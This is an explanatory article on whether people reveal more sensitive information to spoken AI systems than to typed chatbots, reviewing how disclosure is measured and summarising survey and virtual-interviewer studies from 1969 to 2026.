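# Do people disclose more sensitive information to voiced AI than to text AI?

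## Voiced AI, text AI and what counts as disclosure

Voiced AI is any AI system that a person speaks to, that speaks to the person, or both. With text AI, the person types and reads. People use the two for much the same purposes, from looking up a recipe to talking through a divorce, and reveal things about themselves as they do. For decades, psychologists, survey researchers and interface designers have asked versions of the question of whether people tell a machine more when speech is involved, especially information that could embarrass or harm them. The question now matters in practice because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold long conversations aloud.

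OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people a week talked to ChatGPT in July 2026 through features such as Voice and Dictation. By early November the number was 250 million, or roughly one in five of ChatGPT's approximately 1.2 billion weekly users, according to remarks by Adam Fry, who leads its consumer product, in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Both counts include people who dictate a message and read the reply as well as people who converse aloud, so neither shows how common full spoken conversation is.

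Voice could plausibly make people disclose more or less to an AI. They may disclose more because a spoken exchange feels more like a phone call than like a form, talking takes less effort than typing, and they can't delete a sentence they have already said. They may disclose less because someone in the next room could overhear, or because a machine that sounds like a person may also seem to judge like one. Bonezzi, Melzner and Meyvis examine the mechanisms on each side in *Information Disclosure in the Era of Voice Technology* (Journal of Marketing, 2023). In their own summary of the article, *Do We Reveal More or Less About Ourselves*, they write that speaking to technology sometimes increases and sometimes decreases what people choose to say. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a large randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI,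 people who typed to a chatbot scored higher on self-disclosure than people who spoke to it, contrary to the usual guess that voice encourages disclosure.

### Self-disclosure and sensitive information

Self-disclosure means telling another party something about oneself that it did not already know. Joinson and Paine defined it in much the same way in their 2007 book chapter, *Self-disclosure, Privacy and the Internet*, and included disclosure to organisations as well as to people. When a user tells a chatbot something, the company that runs it receives the information.

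Psychologists usually define self-disclosure as voluntary, as do Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal (2026) in *Personally speaking*. Their participants talked to a daily planner, a "Wizard of Oz" system in which a hidden human plays the part of the software. The planner was meant to organise people's days and offered almost no social response, but participants still told it things about themselves fairly often, and continued to do so over several sessions. Disclosure to machines is therefore not confined to companion apps or chatbots that imitate therapists.

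Disclosure varies in breadth, the range of topics a person opens up about, and depth, how personal the information is. According to EBSCO's *Self-disclosure*, the distinction goes back to the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor, who argued in a 1973 book that both increase as a relationship develops, with breadth increasing first. They sorted depth into three layers: biographical facts such as age (peripheral), attitudes and opinions (intermediate), and fears, needs and deeply held beliefs (core). Researchers have used these layers, among other methods, to score how much people disclose in a conversation.

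Depth and sensitivity often go together, but they are different properties. A textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges treats them as one, defining depth as how personal or sensitive the information is. A thief could do great damage with a bank account number, and a violent former partner could do the same with a home address, although both belong to Altman and Taylor's outermost layer. A person's private doubts about the meaning of life lie near the core, but exposing them would do little harm in most settings.

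Sensitive information is personal information whose exposure could embarrass or harm the person. Standard examples are details about health, sex, money, crime and identity. Survey researchers define sensitivity in terms of the question asked. *Development and Evaluation of the Brief Sexual Openness Scale* describes a question as sensitive to the extent that a person finds it intrusive, fears the consequences of the answer getting out, or feels pressure to give a respectable answer. These reactions vary from person to person, so a question about heroin is easy for most people to answer but very hard for someone who uses it.

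People also regard some channels as more sensitive than others, regardless of what they share through them. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of survey respondents rated chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered it more sensitive than the contents of their email but less sensitive than their phone conversations by text or voice. These ratings measure attitudes and do not show how carefully the same people behave during a conversation.

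### Input mode and output mode

"Talking to an AI" can mean any of four combinations of input and output mode. The input mode is how the user answers, by speaking or typing. The output mode is how the AI addresses the user, by speech or text.

| | Machine replies in text | Machine replies in speech |
|---|---|---|
| User types | Typing a question to a chatbot and reading the answer | Typing a question and listening as the machine reads the answer aloud |
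| User speaks | Dictating a message to a text chatbot and reading the answer | Full spoken conversation, as with ChatGPT Voice or a smart speaker |

In text AI, the user types and reads. Voiced AI covers the other three combinations, which may affect people differently: speaking and reading, typing and listening, and speaking and listening. A user who speaks can be overheard and can't revise a sentence before sending it. Hearing the AI's voice has neither effect, though it may strengthen the feeling that someone is listening. An experiment that compares typed chat with spoken conversation changes both modes at once, so the experimenter can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the user's speech or the AI's voice.

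Survey researchers have long used systems in which a voice asks the questions but the respondent can answer without speaking. In audio-CASI (audio computer-assisted self-interviewing), a computer reads the questions aloud through headphones and the respondent answers by key or touch. In interactive voice response (IVR), a recorded voice asks the questions over the telephone and the respondent either speaks or presses keys. Neither method needs a language model, but both separate what the respondent hears from how the respondent answers, which few studies of modern chatbots do.

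### How a voice model works

Engineers build voiced AI in two main ways. The older design chains three models. One transcribes the user's speech, a language model replies to the transcript in text, and the last turns that reply into speech. The original ChatGPT Voice worked like this. OpenAI now concedes that in such a chain "information could be lost across models" and that the responses were slow and stilted.

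The newer design is a single model that takes in sound and produces sound directly. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode worked this way, but it took turns with the user, waiting for silence before it replied. GPT‑Live, which OpenAI began rolling out in July 2026, is "full-duplex", meaning it listens and speaks at the same time. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks or stay quiet while the user thinks, and it passes harder questions to a separate frontier model in the background. Other developers had built full-duplex models earlier, on a smaller scale. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the approach to Moshi, which the research lab Kyutai released in 2024, and to PersonaPlex, which Nvidia built on Moshi and released in January 2026.

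The two designs handle tone of voice differently. Suppose a user says "I'm fine" with a breaking voice. In a simple chain, the language model receives only the words "I'm fine" from the speech recogniser. A model that takes in the sound itself also receives the pitch, pace and hesitation, so it can in principle react to them, perhaps by asking what is wrong. Whether a particular model does so depends on its training. Even with a chain, if the speech recogniser runs on the company's servers, the company has the recording at least until it is transcribed.

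The timing of a voice system's replies may also affect disclosure. OpenAI admits that its turn-based models could mistake a brief pause for the end of a turn and interrupt. People tend to pause before a difficult admission, and an interruption at that moment makes it easy not to go on. If so, experiments on older voice systems could understate what people would tell a current one. This is conjecture, but it is a good reason to check which kind of system an experiment used before applying its result to 2026 products.

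### Words and sounds

A person who types "I haven't slept properly since I lost my job" into a chatbot reveals insomnia and unemployment. If they say the same words aloud, the recording may also capture a hoarse voice, a regional accent, a slight slur and a baby crying in the next room.

Verbal disclosure is what a person reveals in words, spoken or typed. Nonverbal disclosure is what a recording reveals apart from the words, through the sound of the voice and the surroundings. Bonezzi and colleagues make the same distinction, and write that people give verbal information voluntarily, whereas the microphone picks up "paralanguage" (how something is said) and background noise whether the speaker means it to or not. They say a listener or a program could try to infer things such as emotions, health conditions, current activities, ethnicity and personality from these sounds, with varying success.

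Nonverbal disclosure is thus not self-disclosure in the strict sense, because the speaker has not decided to tell anyone anything. Studies that count disclosures in transcripts will miss it entirely, so they may be a poor guide to what people reveal, even if they accurately measure what people are willing to say.

### Presence, reputation and anonymity

Three ideas from psychology and survey research come up again and again in explanations of why people hold back or open up.

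Social presence is the sense that someone is there on the other side of the exchange. Ferland and colleagues review a long line of research in which people responded socially to computers even when the cues were rudimentary, and they single out language and voice as cues that the human mind is especially attuned to. The effect of presence on disclosure is hard to predict, because a listener who seems real can invite confidences but can also seem capable of disapproval. In experiments that Joinson published in 2001, pairs of people disclosed more when they typed to each other than when they met face to face, and adding a video link to the typed discussion lowered disclosure to about the face-to-face level. Those participants were dealing with other humans, and the added cue was video, so the result is only suggestive for a machine with a voice.

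Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good, such as understating one's drinking or overstating one's exercise. *Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?* lists income, body weight, smoking and drug use as topics prone to it. In their 2007 review, *Sensitive questions in surveys*, Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is quite common and largely situational. It depends on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report and on the design of the survey. Because misreporting depends so much on the situation, it might also depend on whether people type or speak their answers.

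Perceived anonymity is how far a person believes that their answers cannot be traced to them. This belief can be wrong. Someone using a paid chatbot account may feel anonymous even though the company has their name and card number. Speaking could weaken the feeling, since people know that a voice can be recognised. Joinson and Paine noticed a paradox in the internet of the early 2000s. People confided freely in strangers online, often under pseudonyms, but refused to give personal details to commercial websites, mostly because they distrusted what would happen to the data. A chatbot resembles both the stranger and the commercial website, and it is hard to predict which one a user will have in mind.

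### Three versions of the question

"Do people disclose more to voiced AI?" can mean at least three things: whether a person admits more per question, whether they reveal more in total, or whether the company learns more. These questions can have different answers, and much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from treating them as one.

Whether speakers or typists disclose more can depend on how disclosure is measured. In an invented example, one user types 300 words to a chatbot in ten minutes and reveals six sensitive details, while another speaks 900 words in six minutes and reveals nine. The speaker reveals half as many details per hundred words (one against two), but more in total and more per minute (1.5 against 0.6).

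The disclosure rate is the amount of sensitive information a person reveals per question, per word or per minute, and it means little without its unit. Total disclosure is the rate multiplied by the number of questions, words or minutes. A survey with a fixed list of questions measures the rate per question and keeps the amount people say nearly constant. In an open conversation that amount can vary, so a voice mode could raise total disclosure because talking is quick and people go on longer, even if they are no more candid.

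Neither figure captures everything the company learns, which also includes nonverbal disclosure, if the company keeps or analyses the sound, and anything it can infer from the words. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) starts from the observation that small clues add up over a long conversation until an outsider can infer things the user never meant to reveal. This happens in text as well as in speech. Suppose the typist mentions a night shift, a bus route and a particular ward, but never names an employer. A reader could probably guess the hospital. The speaker in the example may have mentioned none of these, but a ward announcement in the background could still reveal the hospital.

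The right measure of disclosure depends on who is asking. A survey researcher who wants honest answers about drug use needs to know how often people admit to it when asked. Someone worried about a data breach has more reason to ask how much sensitive information the company holds, however the company got it.

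## How disclosure is measured

Researchers measure disclosure to machines by asking people what they would share, counting admissions in answers to fixed questions, counting refusals, rating transcripts by hand, having a language model rate them, or classifying them word by word. Each method misses something that another captures.

### Stated willingness to share

The easiest method is to ask people what they would be willing to share. *Trusting in Machines*, a 2018 field experiment, had over 300 people talk or type to a phone chatbot, then measured how willing they were to share personal information with it, such as their location or credit card details. Such questions can cover information that researchers could hardly collect for real, and everyone answers the same ones, regardless of how much they said to the chatbot.

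Survey questions about willingness to disclose don't measure what people actually disclose. Someone can say in a survey that they would never discuss their drinking with a chatbot, and then do it later that day. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) measured both attitudes and behaviour. Participants rated on seven items how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots. The study also sorted the actual messages into three levels: no mention of the user, a mention without sensitive content, and personal, sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content. Using both measures to compare voice and text could show whether the mode changes what people disclose or only how they feel about disclosing it.

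### Admissions and refusals

A survey can ask everyone the same sensitive question, such as whether they have ever shoplifted, and count how many say yes. This count is a good test of how candid people are when asked directly, but it misses anything they disclose without being asked.

Some people withhold information by skipping the question or ending the interview, and an analysis of completed answers leaves them out. In a hypothetical study, 100 people are interviewed by text and 100 by voice, and 20 in each group have used heroin. In the text group, ten of the 20 admit it and ten deny it, so the admission rate is 10%. In the voice group, ten admit it and the other ten hang up, so the rate among those who answered is ten in 90, or 11%. Voice appears to produce slightly more disclosure, even though the same number of people admitted heroin use in both groups.

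Refusals are also hard to interpret, since a person may quit out of boredom or because the machine keeps mishearing them. In open conversation there is often nothing to refuse, because people can avoid a subject by not bringing it up.

### When more admissions are not more truthful

Survey researchers rarely know the true answers, so they usually assume that "more is better", meaning that the method that draws the most admissions of embarrassing behaviour is the most accurate. *Sensitive questions in surveys* supports this assumption, describing respondents as editing their answers to avoid embarrassment, and Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite an estimate that 30–70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their use. For behaviour that people are proud of, researchers assume that lower figures are more accurate, because people tend to overreport it. Early American election surveys,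 for example, overstated turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points.

The assumption that higher reports are more honest fails when some people feel pressure to overreport and others to underreport. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, give the number of sexual partners as a well-known example, since men may be tempted to round up and women to round down. Combining questions about desirable and undesirable behaviours causes a similar problem. Grau, Zierau and Blohm (2026), in *The Impact Of Voice Interfaces On Strategic Misreporting During Self-Disclosure*, had 155 people report health behaviours by voice or text. Voice users gave fewer self-flattering answers about desirable behaviours, while the groups did not differ significantly on undesirable ones. A simple count of reported behaviours would make the voice users look less open, although they may have been more honest.

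A higher count can also come from mistakes. Höglinger and Jann showed this with 6,152 online participants who could win $2 by lying about the roll of a die. In one game, players privately predicted the roll and then said whether they had been right. One in six should be right by chance, so the excess of claimed wins shows how many cheated, around 25%. When the researchers asked directly, fewer than 5% admitted cheating.

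Another group answered using the "crosswise model", a technique that hides individual answers. It pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether one's mother was born in January or February, and the respondent reveals only whether the two answers match. If a share *p* of people would say yes to the harmless question and a share *s* report a match, the estimated share of cheaters is (*s* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1). The estimate was a little over 15%, the highest of any technique, so by the usual rule of favoring the highest estimate, the crosswise model was judged best.

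But the crosswise model's formula gives wrong estimates when people answer at random. They report a match half the time, so the formula counts half of them as cheaters. With this technique, nearly 30% of cheaters admitted cheating, compared with 10% under direct questions, but 10.7% of honest players were also counted as cheaters. In a second game, the software recorded the roll and only about 5% cheated. Direct questions gave roughly the right rate, while the crosswise model overestimated it by about eight percentage points.

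With voiced AI, speech recognition errors can create false admissions. If 5% of people truly say yes to a question and the recogniser flips 2% of all answers, 6.8% of the recorded answers will be yes. That is an increase of more than a third, even though nobody was more candid.

The reliability of the more-is-better rule depends on how common the behaviour is. *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, a review, counts 39 studies that applied the rule, of which 22 upheld it and 17 concluded that more is not always better. However, *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model* found many more false denials than false admissions, although false admissions occurred under every method, including direct questioning. The higher figure is therefore usually closer to the truth for a common embarrassing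 behaviour, but for a rare one a few errors can account for the whole difference. Even when the higher figure is more accurate, the rule cannot show how close it is to the truth, a limitation that *Nothing but the truth?* notes in its own results.

Researchers with records of each person's true status can count false denials and false admissions separately, as one survey of university alumni did with grade records. Knowing only the group's true total is not enough, because the two errors can cancel out. But no such records exist for most of what people confide to an AI, such as loneliness or doubts about a marriage.

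### Human ratings

In an open conversation, researchers must judge which remarks count as disclosure. In the daily-planner study by Ferland and colleagues, four team members read the transcripts of 114 sessions with 33 speakers and picked out 256 possible disclosures. Experts narrowed these to 176, and 37 new raters each judged 68 of them by answering seven questions. The first was whether the remark was self-disclosure, and the rest covered six dimensions of its meaning.

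| What the rater judges | How the rater answers |
|---|---|
| Whether it is self-disclosure | Yes, possibly or no |
| Topic | Two or three from a list of 12, such as health, finances or family, plus "other" |
| Mental verb (the mental activity involved) | Two or three from a list of eight, such as memory, habit or preference |
| Intimacy | 1 (low) to 5 (high) |
| Emotional valence | 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive) |
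| Relation to the machine's previous remark | 1 (unrelated) to 5 (highly related) |
| What one could infer about the speaker | Up to three answers in the rater's own words |

The number of different topics measures breadth and the intimacy score measures depth, but neither isolates sensitive information. Raters put about 55% of topic labels under work or study and only 5% under health, so most of these disclosures were unlikely to embarrass anyone. The scheme also defines intimacy as how personal *or* sensitive a remark is, so the score doesn't separate depth from sensitivity.

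The inference question measures what people can conclude from a remark, which the other six questions don't cover. One speaker said a snack had been bigger than planned "because I was angry about the test", and raters concluded that the speaker was a student and perhaps had disordered eating. Together, the raters made about 20 distinct inferences per remark on average. Some were guesses. For example, one rater concluded from a remark about baking sweet rolls that the speaker might play the video game Skyrim.

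Raters often disagree about mild cases. At least 85% of raters answered "yes" or "possibly" to the first question for 87 of the 176 remarks, but fewer than two-thirds did for 40 remarks. They agreed more when the remark was intimate. A study that relies on one or two raters may therefore count deep disclosures fairly well but shallow ones inconsistently.

Researchers usually report agreement between raters as kappa, which is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa tends to be higher for concrete facts than for matters of degree. In *CARE-SD* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026), two people marked whether employees had revealed security incidents, habits or worries in interviews, and kappa was 0.86 to 0.90. In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025), four students trained for two weeks to rate each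 turn as high or low in two types of intimacy, and their kappas were 0.57 and 0.63. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), the two annotators' kappa was 0.73 for how vulnerable users made themselves, but 0.31 for how much the bot disclosed.

### Automatic classifiers

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The trial produced hundreds of thousands of messages, too many to rate by hand, so the researchers used a language model to apply a rating scheme that others had written for human judges. The model gives each message separate scores from 1 to 3 for information, thoughts and feelings. "I'm 25, and I work at a local bakery" scores 2 for information, while a message describing years of insomnia and several failed medications scores 3. The top level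 covers appearance, personal experiences and problem behaviour, so a home address does not clearly fit there.

A language model can come close to human judgement on average and still do badly on particular categories. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the model agreed with the human majority (kappa 0.57) nearly as well as the humans agreed with one another (0.61). But when two researchers read every message the model had flagged as sensitive, they confirmed 69 of 81 cases of suicidal thoughts and only 82 of 133 cases of violent thoughts. This check removes false alarms but cannot find disclosures the model missed.

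Disclosure is hard to measure partly because people disclose things in passing while they ask for help. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) tested a classifier that sorts conversations into Asking, Doing or Expressing. The classifier found 78% of the conversations that humans had labelled Expressing, but only 35% of its Expressing labels matched theirs. Many of the mismatches contained personal disclosures mixed in with practical requests. Adeseye and colleagues also warn that models may attribute an incident to someone who was only discussing a hypothetical one.

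Finer classifiers label individual words. *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures* (2024) used one that assigns each word to one of 17 categories of disclosure or to none. It scored 75% on F1, which combines the share of flagged words that are correct with the share of disclosing words that the classifier finds. It scored 82% on the simpler task of separating disclosure from non-disclosure. Word-level labels are well suited to computing a rate per word, but they miss what a reader could infer from several innocuous remarks together.

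The crudest tools count words from a list. Ferland and colleagues tested a standard program whose "authenticity" score is meant to rise with self-disclosing language. Remarks that nearly all raters recognised as disclosure scored 91 out of 100, only slightly higher than the 86 for what the same speakers had said two turns earlier.

The main danger in comparing voice and text is that a classifier may work better in one mode than in the other. The word-level classifier was trained on Reddit posts, but people speaking aloud hesitate, repeat themselves and abandon sentences. Researchers should therefore check a classifier against human ratings separately for typed messages and for transcripts of speech.

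### The choice of unit

Even when researchers count sensitive items perfectly, text users can disclose more per word while voice users disclose more in total, because the voice users produce more words. Suppose text users reveal 10 sensitive items per 1,000 words and type 400 words, while voice users reveal 6 per 1,000 and speak 900. Text users then reveal 4 items and voice users 5.4. At the same rate, voice users would exceed the text users' 4 items once they spoke more than about 667 words.

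The gap in length is realistic. *Examining Input Modalities and Visual Feedback Designs in Mobile Expressive Writing* (2024) reviews earlier research that found speech input on phones faster than typing and richer in content. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text chatbot, compared with 5.56 and 6.16 minutes with its two voices. People who talked more to the planner also disclosed more (a correlation of 0.45). Fillers such as "um, I mean" also lower the per-word rate for speech, because they add words without adding information.

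Measuring disclosure per message can make speech seem less revealing than text, even when people say the same things. Fang and colleagues note that people may put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time aloud. Their scoring scheme gives each message the highest level that any part of it reaches. Suppose someone asks for a soup recipe, asks whether the soup freezes, and mentions a recent hospital stay for drinking. Typed as one message, this scores 3 for information. Spoken as three messages, the same words score 1, 1 and 3, an average of 1.7.

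Researchers can avoid choosing whichever unit makes their results look best by naming their main unit before they collect data and reporting the disclosure rate together with the number of words or minutes.

### How many people a study needs

Small studies can reliably detect only large effects. With *n* people in each of two groups and the usual two-sided 5% test, the smallest difference a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the cut-off for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin for 80% power. With 61 people per group, the smallest such difference is about 0.5 standard deviations.

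Half a standard deviation is a big difference for something as variable as disclosure. In the planner study, the 28 people who disclosed anything made 9.1 disclosures on average, with a standard deviation of 8.9, and one of them made 37. Half a standard deviation there is about 4.5 disclosures, almost half the average. If voice raised disclosure by a quarter among people like these, a study with 61 people per group would miss the increase more often than not.

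Comparing percentages requires even larger groups. Distinguishing an admission rate of 40% per question from one of 50% takes about 385 people per group, and distinguishing 45% from 50% takes about 1,560. If the 155 participants in the experiment by Grau and colleagues were split evenly, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.45 standard deviations. The experiment found no significant difference on undesirable behaviours, but this does not rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

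The *n* in the formula is the number of people, so a study with more than 300,000 messages from 981 participants still has a sample size of 981. The large number of messages only makes the measurement of each participant more precise. Unreliable ratings increase the number of participants needed. If only 60% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, a true gap of 0.5 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.39 in the measured scores, and detecting it takes two-thirds more participants.

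### What else differs between voice and text

If voice and text users differ in something besides the mode, that difference can bias the comparison even in a large sample. For example, speech recognition errors can remove a drug's name from the transcript, or cause an irrelevant reply that discourages the speaker from saying more. Typed messages have typos, but no equivalent of either problem.

Studies that compare voice with text often change the chatbot's personality too. Fang and colleagues compared ordinary ChatGPT in text with two voice versions, one instructed to be "formal, composed, and efficient" and the other "delightful, spirited, and captivating". These instructions affected the wording of the replies as well as the sound. If people disclosed less to the formal voice than to text, the formal manner could be the reason, rather than the use of voice.

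Outside experiments, people choose whether to type or speak, and their choice may depend on the topic. If someone types about an affair and uses voice for recipes, their text logs will contain more sensitive information whether or not typing itself affects disclosure. Random assignment solves this problem only if people use the mode they are assigned. In the trial, participants in the voice groups could still type, and the researchers excluded those who did not keep to their assigned mode.

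Exclusions and drop-out can also make randomly assigned groups no longer comparable. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial, 981 completed it. The trial also excluded anyone who averaged fewer than ten messages a session, and these users are plausibly among the least forthcoming. If one mode loses more of them than another, the remaining participants in that mode will look more open.

Privacy may also affect disclosure, since most people can be overheard when they speak. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing's greater privacy in public may explain part of their result, though they did not record where people used the chatbot. A laboratory doesn't guarantee privacy either, as a researcher sometimes sat in the room while people talked to the planner.

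Finally, the novelty of voice may affect how people respond to it. Almost 70% of the trial's participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, while about half used the text version at least a few times a week. An unfamiliar system can make people playful or stiff, and either effect could wear off. Disclosure to the planner continued over four sessions, which suggests that novelty doesn't fully explain it, but those sessions spanned only two days.

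### A better experiment

Varying input mode and output mode independently would deal with most of these problems. In this design, half the participants are randomly assigned to speak and half to type. Within each half, some are randomly assigned to get the machine's answers aloud and others in text. *Trusting in Machines* used this design, though it measured only stated willingness to share.

Every participant contributes to two comparisons, speakers against typists and listeners against readers. About 770 people would therefore be enough to tell 40% from 50% in either comparison. Testing whether speaking matters more when the machine also speaks would take about four times as many people, if the difference to be detected were also ten points.

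The same language model, with the same instructions, should write all the replies, and a speech synthesiser should read them aloud in the voice condition. Participants should sit alone behind a closed door and return for several sessions after a practice run. Someone should correct the speech recogniser's transcripts against the recordings and remove the ums, so that raters can't easily tell who spoke and who typed. The analysis should include everyone, even those who quit, and the researchers should report refusals and break-offs separately.

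Each session could begin with fixed questions, including a few whose answers the researchers can verify, such as whether the participant cheated in a dice game. An open conversation would follow. Researchers could then measure the admission rate per question, the disclosure rate per word and total disclosure for the same people.

This much control makes the experiment less like ordinary use. A reply that reads well on a screen can be tedious to listen to, and a synthesiser reading out finished text can't say "mhmm" or wait through a pause as GPT‑Live does. Testing people in a closed room also doesn't show what they would say on a bus. A second experiment could compare voice and text products as companies sell them, and vary whether anyone else can hear the participant.

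## Telling a machine rather than a person

People decide what to reveal partly by guessing how the listener will react. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023) describe one model of this decision, Omarzu's Disclosure Decision Model. A person considers whether disclosure could bring a social benefit, such as affirmation or relief from distress, whether it is a plausible way to get that benefit, and how much it risks rejection or embarrassment. Replacing a human listener with a machine can change both the benefit and the risk.

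People may admit more about their drinking to a computer because it won't think less of them and they don't have to watch anyone's face while answering. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, add that people may become absorbed in the task and forget that someone will read their answers, or have the impression that the answers disappear into the machine. Both are mistakes about who will read the answers, so people may become less candid once they understand the technology better.

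Confiding in a machine can be riskier than confiding in a friend, because a computer can store the exact words, while a friend may forget or misremember them. Weisband and Kiesler warned that American courts could treat electronic forms as documentary evidence. They also described six assistants at William Morris who lost their jobs when candid emails about their bosses reached an administrator by mistake.

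Someone who wants comfort may also see little point in confiding in software that can't understand or care. Stock and colleagues cite research which found that people are more willing to talk about a medical diagnosis when they expect the response to help. People might therefore readily tell a machine facts they are ashamed of, but be reluctant to share feelings for which they want sympathy.

### Computer forms from 1969 to 1994

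Weisband and Kiesler combined 39 published experiments that compared computer questionnaires with face-to-face interviews or paper forms. On average, people disclosed 0.33 standard deviations more by computer. If scores follow a bell curve, the average computer respondent disclosed more than about 63% of the people who answered by the other method. Results varied across experiments far more than chance would explain, and the mean difference fell to 0.21 when the researchers removed six outliers.

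| Experiments or measures | Extra disclosure by computer, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Compared with a face-to-face interview | 0.62 |
| Compared with a paper form | 0.20 |
| Sensitive questions | 0.35 |
| Other questions | 0.16 |
| Respondent alone at the computer | 0.26 |
| Other people present | 0.15 |
| Published 1969–1982 | 0.63 |
| Published 1983–1986 | 0.28 |
| Published 1987–1991 | 0.44 |

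The computer's advantage over an interviewer was three times its advantage over a paper form. Paper forms don't involve an interviewer either, so most of the gain over interviews probably came from removing the person, and a little from the computer itself. The difference between answering alone and answering with others present fits this explanation, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The advantage shrank unevenly over the years. It was significantly smaller in experiments published from 1992 to 1994 than in those from 1987 to 1991, but it did not disappear. Earlier researchers had asked more sensitive questions and studied more patients, but neither difference fully explained the decline. Weisband and Kiesler suspected that people had become wiser about computers. Their data gave this idea little support, because the effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers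 best, than among other adults.

Changes in the software may have mattered more. Many early programs didn't let people change an earlier answer, so respondents may have revealed things they would have crossed out on paper. Later programs looked more like printed forms, which may have reminded people that someone was assessing them. Weisband and Kiesler couldn't test this explanation because few researchers had described their screens in enough detail.

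A later and much larger meta-analysis suggests the advantage of computers over paper lasted. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* covers 460 effect sizes and 125,672 respondents. People reported more undesirable behaviour by computer than on paper, especially when the behaviour was highly sensitive and when they answered individually.

### Believing that no one is listening

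A form differs from an interview in many ways besides the absence of a person. To isolate the effect of believing that a person is listening, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues kept the interviewer the same and changed only what they told participants about it (*It's Only a Computer*, 2014). Participants talked aloud to SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen who asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, nodded, and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that."

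The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer. They told others that it was "like a puppet", and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose its replies. In both groups, software actually ran the interviewer for some participants and a hidden human ran it for others. This let the researchers separate the effect of what participants believed from the effect of who was actually in control.

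Among the 154 people in the analysis, those who believed they were talking to a computer scored lower on fear of being judged than those who believed a human was in control (16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower on a questionnaire that measures how hard people try to look good (56.3 against 59.8). Who was actually in control made no significant difference to either score. The paper reports the gap in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its published means and standard errors give about 0.4.

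One participant who believed that people were listening told the researchers, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The conference paper's scores come only from questionnaires that people filled in after the interview, so they don't show whether others held back too. Lucas and several of the same colleagues published a fuller account in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2014. They have since summarised it as showing that people disclosed more personal details when they believed the interviewer was autonomous. USC Today, the university's news site, went further and reported that people were "more honest about their symptoms", which greater disclosure suggests but doesn't prove.

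The researchers recruited 239 people and dropped more than a third, including everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. People who doubted what they were told about the interviewer may differ from people who believed it, so the exclusions could have made the two groups less comparable.

The story also changed participants' beliefs about both whether the interviewer was a machine and whether a stranger was watching. A user of a commercial chatbot may know that it is software and still suspect that the company's employees read the conversations. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit would remain for that user.

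A single interview also can't show how people behave once they get used to the machine. Gratch and colleagues cite earlier research by Vardoulakis in which patients gave increasingly self-flattering answers to a virtual human over time, while patients who used a text system gave less flattering ones.

### Warmth as well as anonymity

An anonymous form may reduce the fear of judgement, but it does little to put people at ease. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) tested whether a virtual interviewer could offer both anonymity and rapport, the feeling of connection that builds in a good conversation. They asked 24 members of the Colorado National Guard, just back from a year in Afghanistan, about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. Each person answered on the official form that goes into their military record, on an anonymous computer form,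 and aloud to the virtual interviewer.

On average, the soldiers reported 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to the virtual interviewer. However, the forms asked yes-or-no questions about the past month, while the interviewer asked people to talk about "any bad dreams" they'd had. The researchers then repeated the comparison with 126 current and former service members, using identical wording. The averages were 1.05 on the anonymous form and 1.21 to the interviewer, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08).

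The gap was larger among people with milder symptoms on a separate questionnaire, at 0.17 against 0.53. This split may exaggerate the contrast, because people who play down their symptoms on one written questionnaire probably do so on another. The low-scoring group will therefore contain many people whose spoken answers look fuller than their written ones.

Rapport is only one possible explanation for these results. Everyone completed the anonymous form first, so they had already thought about the questions before the interview. Speaking also gave them more opportunity to mention a symptom in passing. The experiments show that people don't necessarily admit less when they speak to a machine, but none included a human interviewer, so they can't show that the machine did better than a person would have.

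### Whether a face inhibits disclosure

If people are candid with machines because they feel unobserved, giving the machine a face could make them less candid. *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* (Lind et al., 2013) reports a laboratory test of this with 235 respondents. It compared four conditions: a human interviewer face to face, a computer that read the questions aloud with no face (audio-CASI), and two animated interviewers, one with more facial movement than the other. All four used the same human interviewer's voice, and the animated faces copied that interviewer's movements.

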